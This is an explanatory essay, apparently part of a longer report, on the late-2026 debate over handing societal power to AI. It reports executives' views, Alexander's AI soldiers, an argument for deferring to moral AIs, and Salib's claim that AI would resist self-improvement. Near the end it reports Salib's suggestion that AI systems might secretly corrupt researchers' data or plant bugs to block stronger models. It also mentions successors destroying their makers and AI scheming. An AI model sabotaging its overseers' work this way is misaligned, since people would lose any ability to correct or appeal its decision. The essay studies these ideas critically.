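In late November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about deliberately giving up human control. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei had come to believe that people will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI. Anthropic disputed this. Dean Ball called handover a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, though he said not everyone who expects it thinks it is good.

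Amodei called the idea that he favored government by AI "absurd". He wrote that supporters of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions since ancient Greece. Even if they were right, he would not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. He has mixed views about automating particular tasks, which he distinguished from governing. Recursive self-improvement is hard to place in either category because it automates a task, but that task is building the systems to which people may later be tempted to hand over power.

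Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also strongly oppose a gradual handover, and Business Today links their opposition to their concern about recursive self-improvement. Altman warned that control could pass to AI accidentally as well as intentionally. In a podcast interview quoted in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he said that people might not be able to regain control once they gave it up. Yet OpenAI is still trying to build an automated AI researcher. Dario Amodei of Anthropic accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. A company can sincerely oppose a handover and still cause one by automating one task after another.

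Scott Alexander defends some forms of handover to AI in Astral Codex Ten, but he rejects "successionism", the view that AI should take over at humanity's expense. He argues that the state exists to provide services such as public order, so people could benefit from letting well-behaved AI provide them. He points out that would-be tyrants now need soldiers and workers to cooperate, but once AI can do both jobs, whoever commands the machines could seize power. He proposes building AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy instead of to any person. He also imagines voters electing an AI president, and AI representatives that each learn one citizen's views and negotiate on that person's behalf.

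Some of these proposals would be easier to correct than others. Voters could remove an AI president at the next election, and citizens could overrule their AI representatives. An army of AI soldiers would be much harder to correct. An official who could retrain them could also make them personally loyal, but if nobody could retrain them, a mistake in their understanding of democracy would be permanent. Alexander admits that this form of handover is "more final" than relying on human soldiers.

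The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because it could produce better results by being wiser, kinder and faster than any person. The author also argues that society already denies children the vote, and that most future minds may be digital, in which case human rule would exclude far more beings than AI rule would. Before handing over these decisions, people should have strong evidence that the AI is not scheming, see it make good decisions where less is at stake, and confirm that it can revise its values for good reasons. The author accepts that present models are not coherent enough.

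The comparison with children is weak because children grow up and get the vote, while adults who handed over power might never get it back. The argument also depends on people recognizing superior moral judgment in a machine, although it starts from the claim that their own is poor. The conditions would protect people only if they were met before the handover, and full RSI could leave no time to test systems on smaller decisions before they became too powerful to remove.

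### Whether AI would decline to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that AI systems would not want to build better ones. If he is right, the decision would look very different. He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand, since his argument requires only that a system act as though it had goals.

Salib argues that a more capable successor would threaten an AI for the same reasons it would threaten people. An AI could give its successor the same training objective, but training often produces a goal that only resembles the intended one. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in settings where chests always outnumbered keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it did not need. A successor might likewise learn goals different from its maker's, and then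 compete with its maker for resources or destroy it.

Whether an AI would choose to improve itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to do so, to recognize the danger, and to align a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks recognizing the danger is the easiest and alignment the hardest. If so, an AI that could improve itself would hold off until it had solved alignment, and progress would level off near human ability unless people pushed it further. An AI that learned alignment early would have no reason to wait, but Salib thinks early learning is likely only if alignment is easy, in which case people could probably solve it too.

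Competition might still push AI systems to improve themselves, as it pushes companies. But Salib thinks AI systems could cooperate more easily than people, because they might be able to show each other their code and because there would be only a few of them at first.

So far, models have done more and more of the work of building their successors. People assigned that work, and present models may lack goals stable enough to protect, so this doesn't refute Salib. But his argument offers lawmakers only limited reassurance, because it excludes AI that people use as a tool for improving AI, and developers are trying to build obedient research models of that kind.

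Even if Salib is right, AI systems that resisted self-improvement would create a new legitimacy problem. He suggests they might also stop people from building stronger models by corrupting researchers' data or planting bugs in their code. That could prevent a catastrophe, but AI would have made the decision, and people would have no way to appeal it.
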